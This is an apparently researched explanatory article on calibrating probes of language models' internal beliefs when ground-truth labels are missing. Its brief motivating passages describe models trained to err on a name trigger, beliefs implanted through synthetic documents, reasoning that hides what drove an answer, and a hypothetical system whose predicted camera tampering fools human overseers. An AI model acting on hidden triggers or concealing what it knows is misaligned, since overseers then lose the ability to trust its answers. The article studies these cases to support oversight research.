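# Calibrating probes for a language model's latent beliefs when there is no ground truth

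## What a belief probe measures

A belief probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers usually interpret that number as the probability that a statement is true, or as the strength of the model's belief in it. A probe is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 turn out to be true. Checking this requires a record of which statements were true, which does not exist for many of the questions on which people most want to know a model's view.

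### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vectors the layers produce are called the model's activations. From the last token's vector in the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

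To train a linear probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and gives each a label: 1 for true, 0 for false. The researcher runs every statement through the model and saves the activations from one layer, usually at the final token, since that position can draw on the whole sentence. The probe multiplies each number in the saved vector h by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

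p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 0.85 gives about 0.7, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights and the bias to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels, while the language model stays fixed.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique for neural networks in general in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing for beliefs to using only a brain scan to tell whether a person thinks a claim is true. Probing can work well on simple statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

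Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation for why a language model might distinguish true sentences from false ones without being trained to label them. In their training data, true statements occur alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that separates the two predicts the following text better. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer toy model and found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

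A probe learns whatever feature separates its labelled examples, and that feature may not be truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, then tested them on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"). Probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the plain statements but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both.

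Some probes are trained without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the same form of probe, with weights, a bias and a sigmoid, but trained it on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, which must have opposite truth values.

### Why look inside the model

A model's latent belief is what it internally treats as true, which can differ from what it outputs. Burns and colleagues point to ordinary training as a cause. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

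In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such a gap. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one dataset, for example, the Bob persona accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts mostly still tracked the correct answer on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

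Written reasoning can also be a poor guide. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed influential news sources from a forecasting model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not.

A gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers can come from a badly placed cut-off between "yes" and "no" rather than from concealment. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered only 50.0% of yes/no questions correctly. Shifting the cut-off by a single fitted constant raised this to 81.0%, so the cut-off accounted for much of the apparent concealment.

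The more ambitious reason for wanting probes is to learn what a model believes about things that people cannot check for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering, but a human watching the footage would see nothing wrong. One could train a "reporter" on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and then ask it about the hard cases. However, two different reporters would do equally well in training: one that translates what the system represents, and one that works out what a human viewer would conclude. Their answers differ only when the human would be fooled. A probe trained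 on human labels could likewise be detecting either what the model represents or what a human would conclude.

### What "0.7" might mean

Suppose a probe gives 200 statements a score of 0.7. If 140 of them are true, the probe is calibrated at that level; if only 100 are true, it is overconfident. The property belongs to groups of cases, and a single statement can neither establish nor refute it. Nor does it guarantee usefulness, since a probe that returned 0.5 for every item in a half-true collection would be perfectly calibrated and would tell nobody anything. (The usual summaries are the expected calibration error, an average gap between probability and frequency, and the Brier score, a mean squared error.)

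Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) stress in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the sigmoid forces a score into the right range but does not calibrate it. They argue that an uncalibrated score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe is too weak to pick up what the model represents. They also test probes on sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which ordinary two-way probes often confidently classify as true or false. Researchers therefore often add a rescaling map, a function fitted after training that turns raw scores into calibrated probabilities. To fit one, they must choose what the probabilities should match, and there are three candidates.

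Under the truth target, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of the statements with that score are true, whether or not the model believes them.

Under the belief target, a probe output of 0.7 means that the model has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 in the statement, whether or not the statement is true. Research in the field often treats estimates of truth as measures of belief. For example, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, train and calibrate their probes on statements with known truth values and then treat the outputs as the model's belief probabilities. They acknowledge this step and describe the outputs as estimates of "epistemic support" rather than direct observations of a unique credence inside the model.

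The remaining candidate is the correctness target, under which 0.7 means that the model's own answer to a question will be right 70% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes of this kind on forecasts marked right or wrong, and the probes were much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated in words. This target has two versions because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the correctness of one particular response from the model's expected accuracy over all the responses it might give. If a model gets a question right in 70% of its attempts, a score of 0.7 has zero error when measured against expected accuracy. Measuring the same score against single responses gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the variance of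 the responses' correctness. For training, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates expected accuracy by sampling 50 answers to each question and counting the correct ones.

The three targets tend to coincide on easy facts, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ when a model is wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false beliefs by training them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. One was that cakes typically bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then applied standard truth probes, trained on general-knowledge questions, to 24 implanted claims of varying plausibility. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

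If such a probe gives the cake statement 0.95 and the model is about that confident, the probe hits the belief target. It misses the truth target, as would be obvious over a set of implanted falsehoods that all scored 0.95. It also misses the correctness target, because a model with this belief will tend to answer "450°F" when asked for the temperature. A probe that returned 0.03 would miss the belief target and hit the other two. Which probe counts as calibrated therefore depends on what the probe is for.

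A probe's training labels do not determine what it measures. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied cases such as a model naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, although its answer to a separate question about her birthplace contradicts this. They trained probes only to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On the model's own mistakes, the probes were better at predicting whether the model would retract its answer than at identifying the answer as wrong. Steering the activations towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering them the other way almost eliminated retractions. Although trained on correctness, the probes had apparently measured something closer to the model's belief at that moment.

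### How ground truth goes missing

The phrase "no ground truth" covers several different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a specialist could check every statement, but specialists are expensive, so few statements are labelled. Mallen and colleagues expect this cost to rise as models take on harder tasks. In other cases there are plenty of labels but some are wrong, which can bias training as well as add noise. Christiano and colleagues observe that if the human labellers ever make a mistake, a reporter that imitates them fits the training data better than an honest one.

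Competent people also disagree on some questions. Herrmann and Levinstein list "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "humans have free will" among the claims that cannot serve as test items, though people would like to know what a model believes about them. Collecting more labels will not help, because the labellers would still disagree.

Other answers are not yet known, or never will be. We will eventually learn whether climate change causes a global recession by 2050, but too late for anyone who needs a calibrated probability now. We will probably never know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

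The last gap applies only to the belief target, and it remains even when every fact is known. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, it does not show how the model classifies that statement or whether the name Bissau appeared in its training data. With people, an experimenter can offer bets or pay for forecasts under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot collect the money and may not care about it. Researchers therefore use substitutes for belief that they can measure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance it takes consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. This definition is workable, but it equates belief with a pattern in the model's answers, and probes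 were meant to find what the model believes regardless of its answers. The probe's output cannot establish belief by itself either, because truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions.

### The question and five answers to it

Views differ on whether a probe's probabilities can be calibrated when labels are few, wrong, disputed or absent, and on what the target should be. One view is that calibration is a relation between probabilities and events, so it is impossible without observed outcomes. A second is that questions with known answers are enough, because a probe calibrated on them can stay calibrated on other questions. A third is that wrong or disputed labels still carry information, and that statistical methods can correct for their faults. A fourth is that the probabilities of related statements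 must be logically consistent, and that this constraint can replace labels. A fifth is that a trusted reference can replace the missing answers, for instance a model whose beliefs are known because someone implanted them. Much of the disagreement is about whether calibration carries over to questions nobody can answer, and whether the model has a belief for the probe to match.

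## How a score separates reliability from resolution

Suppose we run a probe on 100 statements, half of them true. It gives 50 statements a probability of 0.9, and 35 of those are true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.1, and 15 are true. The probe's scores are informative, since the statements with high scores are true more than twice as often as the ones with low scores. They are also overconfident, because 0.9 should have been 0.7 and 0.1 should have been 0.3. Calibration concerns only the overconfidence. Weather forecasters worked out decades ago how to measure informativeness and calibration separately, and their method also shows which measurements are impossible without labels.

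### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability p, given the outcome y. The best-known one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. In the example, a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, and a probability of 0.1 gets the reverse. The penalties total 0.7 for the 70 statements on which the probe leans the right way and 24.3 for the other 30, so the Brier score is 25/100, or 0.25. A probe that returned 0.5 for every statement would get the same score.

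Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The property that he wanted now has the name propriety. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q can do no better, on average, than to report q. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. The average penalty for reporting p, when the true chance is q, is

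q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test, such as the unsquared distance between p and y. With that penalty, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects to get 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so exaggerating lowers the expected penalty. On the 100 statements, the overconfident probe would get a penalty of 0.34, while the corrected probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would get a higher one, 0.42. Rounding every probability to 1 or 0 would get the lowest, 0.30.

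The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, minimises this score on the training labels.

Training a probe with a proper score changes only the probe's weights, so it does not draw out the language model's belief, even though the definition of propriety mentions a forecaster's belief. Such training aims at the probability of the outcome given the available information, because by a theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel, that forecast has the lowest average score. For a probe trained on truth labels, this probability is the share of true statements among those with similar activations, which is the truth target. Aiming at the belief target in the same way would require the model's own credences as labels.

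### Murphy's three terms

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. His derivation was long. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which compares the scores of three sets of probabilities for the same statements:

- the issued probabilities p, here 0.9 and 0.1, with Brier score B(p) = 0.25
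- the recalibrated probabilities q, which replace each issued value by the share of true statements in its group, here 0.7 and 0.3, with B(q) = 0.21
- the base rate r, the overall share of true statements, here 0.5 for everything, with B(r) = 0.25

Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

B(p) = [B(p) − B(q)] − [B(r) − B(q)] + B(r)

The first bracket is the reliability term, 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. The second is the resolution, also 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04. The remaining term is the uncertainty, 0.25.

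That equation would hold for any three numbers. The substance lies in the brackets being equal to Murphy's terms, and the two-line proof above already contains the reason. In a group where the probe gives probability P and a fraction f of the statements is true, the average penalty is (P − f)² + f(1 − f). Recalibration changes P to f and so saves exactly (P − f)². Using the base rate ō instead of f costs an extra (ō − f)². Averaged over groups, with n_k of the N statements in group k, this gives Murphy's formulas:

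reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(P_k − f_k)²
resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − ō)²
uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

In the example, the probe's prediction for each group is 0.2 away from the group's true frequency, and each frequency is 0.2 away from the base rate, so reliability and resolution are both 0.2² = 0.04. (Despite the name, a larger reliability value means a less reliable probe.) The penalty for overconfidence cancels the gain from telling true statements from false ones, so the probe scores the same as a constant prediction of 0.5.

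The probe and the constant 0.5 tie, but rescaling can improve only the probe's score. A map that turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3 would lower that score to 0.21, provided that new statements behave like these. No map can improve the constant 0.5 in this way, because it would still give every statement the same value. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that a forecast computed from another has at most the same resolution, so rescaling can remove miscalibration but cannot add resolution.

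Even a perfectly recalibrated probe may lose information. Suppose the 35 true statements in the upper group are all about geography and the 15 false ones are all about history. A probability of 0.7 is calibrated for the group as a whole but badly wrong for each subject. A check based only on the probe's scores cannot detect this. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is relative to an information level, and that compressing many features into one score can lose information that calibration checks do not show. Kull and Flach call the resulting penalty grouping loss, in a four-part decomposition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) summarises. The concern applies to probes because they reduce the thousands of numbers in a language model's activations to one.

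The uncertainty term depends on the collection of statements, not on the probe, so Brier scores from different collections are hard to compare. If 90% of the statements in a collection are true, a constant prediction of 0.9 scores 0.09. This looks far better than the recalibrated probe's 0.21, although the constant prediction has no resolution. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) warns against such comparisons in medicine and against treating a low Brier score as proof of good calibration. Zero is not a sensible goal either, because perfect probabilities score 0.25 when every event has a 50% chance.

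Siegert's version also lets the user choose the reference. He recommends comparing a forecast with whatever you would use if the forecast were unavailable, and thinks the base rate is often too easy to beat. For a probe, a natural reference is the confidence the model states in words. Resolution would then measure what the recalibrated probe adds to asking the model.

### The same split for other scores

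Murphy's three terms are not peculiar to squared errors. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. (DeGroot and Fienberg had proved this for two-outcome events in 1982, as he acknowledges.) His proof uses two quantities that any such score defines. The entropy of a probability q is the average penalty for reporting q when q is correct. The divergence between p and q is the extra penalty for reporting p instead. For the Brier score the two-line proof gives both: the entropy is q(1 − q) and the divergence is (p − q)². The expected score is then

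the average divergence between issued and recalibrated probabilities (reliability)
− the average divergence between the base rate and the recalibrated probabilities (resolution)
+ the entropy of the base rate (uncertainty)

With the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, the probe in the example gets 0.76, its recalibrated version 0.61 and the constant 0.5 gets 0.69. Reliability is therefore 0.15, resolution 0.08 and uncertainty 0.69. The probe tied with the constant under the Brier score but scores worse here, because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The best possible forecast is the same under all proper scores, but two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this remains so with unlimited data. The choice of score should therefore depend on how the probe will be used. If a single confident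 error would do serious harm, the logarithmic score is more suitable.

### What changes when scores fall into bins

The probe in the example returns only two values. A real probe gives almost every statement a slightly different score, so no two statements share a group, and researchers usually sort the scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 1.0. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that Murphy's three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two further terms make up the difference:

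Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The within-bin variance measures how much the scores inside a bin differ. The within-bin covariance, which includes a factor of two, measures whether the true statements in a bin get the higher scores.

A small change to the example shows the effect of both within-bin terms. Suppose that, of the upper 50 statements, 25 are scored at 0.95, of which 20 are true, and 25 are scored at 0.85, of which 15 are true. Of the lower 50, 25 are scored at 0.05, of which 5 are true, and 25 are scored at 0.15, of which 10 are true. With one bin for each half, the average scores are still 0.9 and 0.1 and the frequencies still 0.7 and 0.3, so the three terms again give 0.25. The actual Brier score is 0.2425, because the within-bin variance adds 0.0025 and the within-bin covariance subtracts 0.01. In Stephenson and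 colleagues' data on sea surface temperatures, the three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

Researchers disagree on where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, arguing that a one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. In the modified example, this raises resolution from 0.04 to 0.0475 and leaves reliability at 0.04. Siegert's score differences include them in reliability, which falls to 0.0325. Treating the four scores as four separate groups gives a reliability of 0.0425 and a resolution of 0.05. All three versions give the same total, 0.2425, but their reliability figures differ, so a published reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

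*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposed setting the bins from the data. Its method, isotonic regression, orders the statements by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share of true statements would otherwise fall as the score rises. In the modified example it keeps all four groups, because the frequencies 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 already rise with the score. The resulting terms, miscalibration and discrimination, correspond to reliability and resolution.

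### Expected calibration error

Papers on probes report the expected calibration error, or ECE, more often than Murphy's reliability term. It also compares the average probability in each bin with the share of true statements there, but uses the absolute gap instead of the squared one:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |average probability in bin b − share of true statements in bin b|

In the original example both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2.

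The ECE does not measure resolution. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an ECE of zero because it matches the base rate, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can drive its ECE towards zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) therefore interprets the ECE only alongside the Brier score and a measure of ranking, which is sound practice for probes too.

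The choice of bins can raise or lower the ECE. Wide bins hide errors. With a single bin from 0 to 1, the overconfident probe in the example has an ECE of zero because its errors in the two halves cancel, leaving the average probability and the frequency both at 0.5. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states the general result that binned calibration error is a weaker notion than unbinned calibration error.

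Narrow bins can make a calibrated probe look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated probe's scores all lie very close to 0.7 or 0.3 and every statement has its own bin, each bin has a frequency of exactly 0 or 1, and the ECE is 0.42. Ordinary bins cause a milder form of this error. If statements with a score of 0.7 are true 70% of the time in the long run, a sample of ten will often contain six or eight true ones, and the gap between the observed frequency and the score averages about 0.11. With 50 statements per bin, it still averages about 0.05. These chance gaps cannot cancel across bins because the formula takes absolute values.

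*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that the standard estimate overstates the binned error by amounts that can differ between models, so ranking models by ECE may put them in the wrong order. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) suggests that the first E in ECE should stand for "estimated" rather than "expected". One remedy, in *V-ECE* (2026), is to fit a recalibration on one part of the data and measure how much it helps on another part. A poor fit can then make the estimate too low, but not too high.

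Probe papers also differ in how they bin predictions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses ten bins with equal numbers of statements, whereas Sarfati and colleagues plot their forecasting probe's calibration in ten bins of equal width. The same probe can get different ECEs under the two schemes, so small differences in ECE between papers are probably not worth interpreting.

### AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, counting a tie as half. The example has 50 true and 50 false statements, which make 2,500 true–false pairs. In 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs, the true statement has 0.9 and the false one 0.1. In 15 × 15 = 225 pairs the reverse holds, and the remaining 1,050 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,225 + 1,050/2) / 2,500 = 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

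AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The recalibrated probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 also have an AUROC of 0.70, and so would 0.51 and 0.49. AUROC is therefore related to resolution and carries no information about calibration.

Experiments on real probes show this difference. On Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting questions, a probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. The probe was therefore better calibrated but no better at ranking forecasts. On mathematics problems, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe had the better AUROC (0.929 against 0.865), but the stated confidence, once recalibrated, had the better ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

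A decomposition can also show that a probe scores poorly because of weak discrimination rather than miscalibration. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained two sets of probes to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The unanswerable training examples kept their passages in one set and had them deleted in the other. The researchers then calibrated both sets of probes on the same labelled examples. On one dataset, with the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Brier scores were 0.088 with passages and 0.106 without. In an isotonic decomposition, the discrimination terms were 0.167 with passages and 0.152 without, while miscalibration differed by only 0.002. Most of the gap in Brier score therefore came from discrimination, and better calibration could not have closed it.

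### Which terms need labels

The table gives the values for the 100 statements and for the two alternatives to the issued probabilities.

| Quantity | Issued (0.9 and 0.1) | Recalibrated (0.7 and 0.3) | Always 0.5 | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Reliability | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | Yes |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Only the share of true statements |
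| ECE | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Sharpness | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | No |
| Self-expected Brier score | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | No |

Calculating uncertainty requires only the fraction of statements that are true. If a collection pairs each statement with its exact negation, that fraction is one half and the uncertainty is 0.25, even if nobody knows which statements are true. Reliability and resolution also require the fraction that are true at each score, but not a label for every statement. For example, it is enough to know that 35 of the 50 statements scored at 0.9 are true and 15 of the 50 scored at 0.1 are true.

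Without those counts, we can tell almost nothing about the probe's quality from its outputs. Suppose we know only that the probe gave 0.9 to 50 statements and 0.1 to another 50, and that half of the 100 statements are true. The Brier score is 0.01 if the true statements are all ones that were given 0.9, and 0.81 if they are all ones that were given 0.1.

Sharpness can be measured without labels because it depends only on the probabilities. One measure is their variance, which is 0.16 for the issued probabilities, since each lies 0.4 from their average. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The calibration condition is essential because an uncalibrated probe's sharpness may be only overconfidence. In a calibrated probe, the stated probabilities equal the observed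 frequencies, so sharpness equals resolution, and both are 0.04 for the recalibrated probe. The issued probabilities are four times as sharp but have the same resolution.

A more tempting label-free quantity is the Brier score that a probe would get on average if all its probabilities were correct. By the two-line proof, a correct probability p has an average penalty of p(1 − p), so this self-expected score is the mean of p(1 − p). In the example it is 0.09, while the real score is 0.25. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, use an identity from the statistician David Spiegelhalter that shows where the rest went:

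(y − p)² = (y − p)(1 − 2p) + p(1 − p)

Averaged over the 100 statements, the part that contains y is 0.16 and the part without it is 0.09. If the probe is calibrated, the part with y averages to zero and the self-expected score is right. If it isn't, we need labels to measure that part.

The self-expected score also improves as a probe becomes more overconfident. Changing the probe's outputs from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its self-expected score to about 0.01 but raises its real Brier score to 0.29. Anyone who chose between the two versions by self-expected score would pick the worse one. Agreement between the two scores does not prove calibration either. A probe that always returns 0.5 gets 0.25 on both scores for any collection, including one in which 90% of the statements are true.

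Estimates of accuracy without labels also assume that the probe is calibrated. If it is, its verdict on a statement with score p is right with probability p when p is at least 0.5, and 1 − p otherwise, so the average of these probabilities estimates its accuracy. In the example, the estimate is 90% and the real accuracy is 70%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes the same failure in other classifiers, whose raw probabilities tend to be overconfident, and calibrates them before averaging. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) also calibrates first, on as few as ten labelled examples, and then uses the unlabelled data.

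## The view that calibration needs observed outcomes

On this view, nobody can establish that a probe is calibrated without observing outcomes, because unlabelled data cannot take their place. Rain forecasters in the United States benefited from having outcomes, but people who build belief probes will find it hard to copy them.

### The same data in two worlds

Suppose nobody knows which statements are true in the earlier example, where the probe scores 50 statements at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1. In world A, each statement's chance of being true equals its score, so about 45 of the high-scoring statements and about 5 of the low-scoring ones are true. In world B, the chances are 0.7 for the high-scoring statements and 0.3 for the low-scoring ones, so about 35 and 15 are true. The probe is calibrated in world A and overconfident in world B, even though the statements, the language model, its activations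 and the probe's scores are the same in both.

A test that uses only the unlabelled data has the same input in both worlds, so it must return "calibrated" with the same probability, a, in both. If its only other answer is "not calibrated", it is wrong with probability 1 − a in world A and with probability a in world B. The two error rates add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. Adding more unlabelled statements, or activations from more layers, doesn't help, because these are also the same in both worlds. The data also can't determine a rescaling map, which should leave 0.9 unchanged in world A and lower it to 0.7 in world B.

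The argument holds even if facts such as the location of Paris are not drawn at random. There are 2^100 ways to mark 100 statements true or false. Some put 45 true statements in the upper group and 5 in the lower, while others put 35 in the upper and 15 in the lower. The unlabelled data can't rule out any of these markings. Knowing the base rate would not help distinguish the two cases, since half of the statements are true in both.

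The argument applies to the truth target but not the belief target, because the model is the same in both worlds and so has the same credences. A probe that matches those credences in one world also matches them in the other. Calibrating a probe to the belief target still requires something to compare the probe with, however, and nobody has a record of a model's credences.

For the truth target, the only way out is an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. Each of the other views needs a different one:

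- Calibrating on questions with known answers requires that statements with a given score be true equally often among the answerable and the unanswerable questions. It is not enough for the two sets to have similar topics or a similar spread of scores.
- Correcting wrong or disputed labels requires a known link between labels and truth, such as how often labellers mark true statements false and false ones true, and whether those rates change with the score.
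- Using logical consistency requires some reason to think that consistent probabilities are also correct. If the lower 50 statements are the negations of the upper 50, every pair of scores adds up to 1 in both worlds, so consistency alone does not separate them.
- Using a trusted reference requires that the reference be right about the questions at issue. If the reference is a model with implanted beliefs, the probe's scores must also relate to belief in the same way in other models.

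Unlabelled data cannot confirm an assumption strong enough to guarantee calibration, because confirming it would also confirm calibration, which unlabelled data cannot do. Support for the assumption has to come from another source.

### How rain probabilities became routine

The Travelers Weather Service, a private company, and the US Weather Bureau began testing rain probability forecasts in the mid-1950s. The Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began issuing them officially nationwide in 1965, as Wilks recounts in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. Each forecast gives the probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain, or the equivalent in melted snow, will fall at a particular measuring point during a stated period.

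Nobody knew at first how far to trust these numbers. Wilks describes how the meteorologist Ed Epstein approached the problem in 1966. Epstein treated the real chance of rain behind a forecast of ρ as uncertain, and gave his initial trust in the forecast a weight L, as if he had already checked L such forecasts. If forecasters then issue ρ on n occasions and it rains on r of them, the best estimate of the real chance is

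(Lρ + r) / (L + n)

Epstein thought that L = 10 described his trust in the forecasts. With that weight, he thought the real chance of rain after a forecast of 0.5 could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If rain followed 700 of the next 1,000 forecasts of 0.5, his estimate would move to 705/1,010, or about 0.70. However many forecasts the Bureau issued, n would stay at zero and his estimate would stay at 0.5 if nobody recorded whether it rained. Epstein's initial uncertainty corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15, and by Wilks's account, the recorded outcomes of half a year of forecasts from 1980, about 12,000 in all, reduce it to around 0.025.

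Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, report three experiments with working forecasters. In Denver, four forecasters predicted high and low temperatures. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the temperature. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time, close to the intended 50% and 75%. The other two were given ranges of fixed width, 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and estimated the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their estimates averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside only 46% and 66% of the time. The format of the question may therefore affect calibration as much as knowledge of the weather does, although with only two forecasters in each group, the difference could also be due to the individuals.

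Forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle gave a probability of rain, looked at a computer's probability for the same event, and then gave a final probability. On average, they moved only about a fifth of the way towards the computer's probability. Researchers needed rain records to find that the computer scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle. The Seattle forecasters therefore had more reason to stay close to their first probability.

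In the third experiment, fourteen forecasters in St. Louis gave probabilities of rain at five points in the city's area and of rain anywhere in the area. Rain at one of the points is also rain in the area, so the area's probability should never be lower than that of any point. On 59 of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the area a lower probability than the highest of the five. On another 685, they gave it a probability equal to the highest, which is correct only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that point. Murphy and Winkler found these errors before they received the rain-gauge readings, because a test of coherence uses only the probabilities. They needed the readings to test calibration, such as whether it rained on 30% of the occasions when a forecaster said 0.3.

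In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes that weather forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

Outcomes also gave forecasters a way to improve. Epstein called it "quality control" when forecasters adjusted their judgement after seeing how often it rained at each stated probability. Benson and Önkal tested this kind of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration. A researcher can use the same information to fit a rescaling map for a probe, which does not adjust itself.

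### Two large checks of rain forecasts

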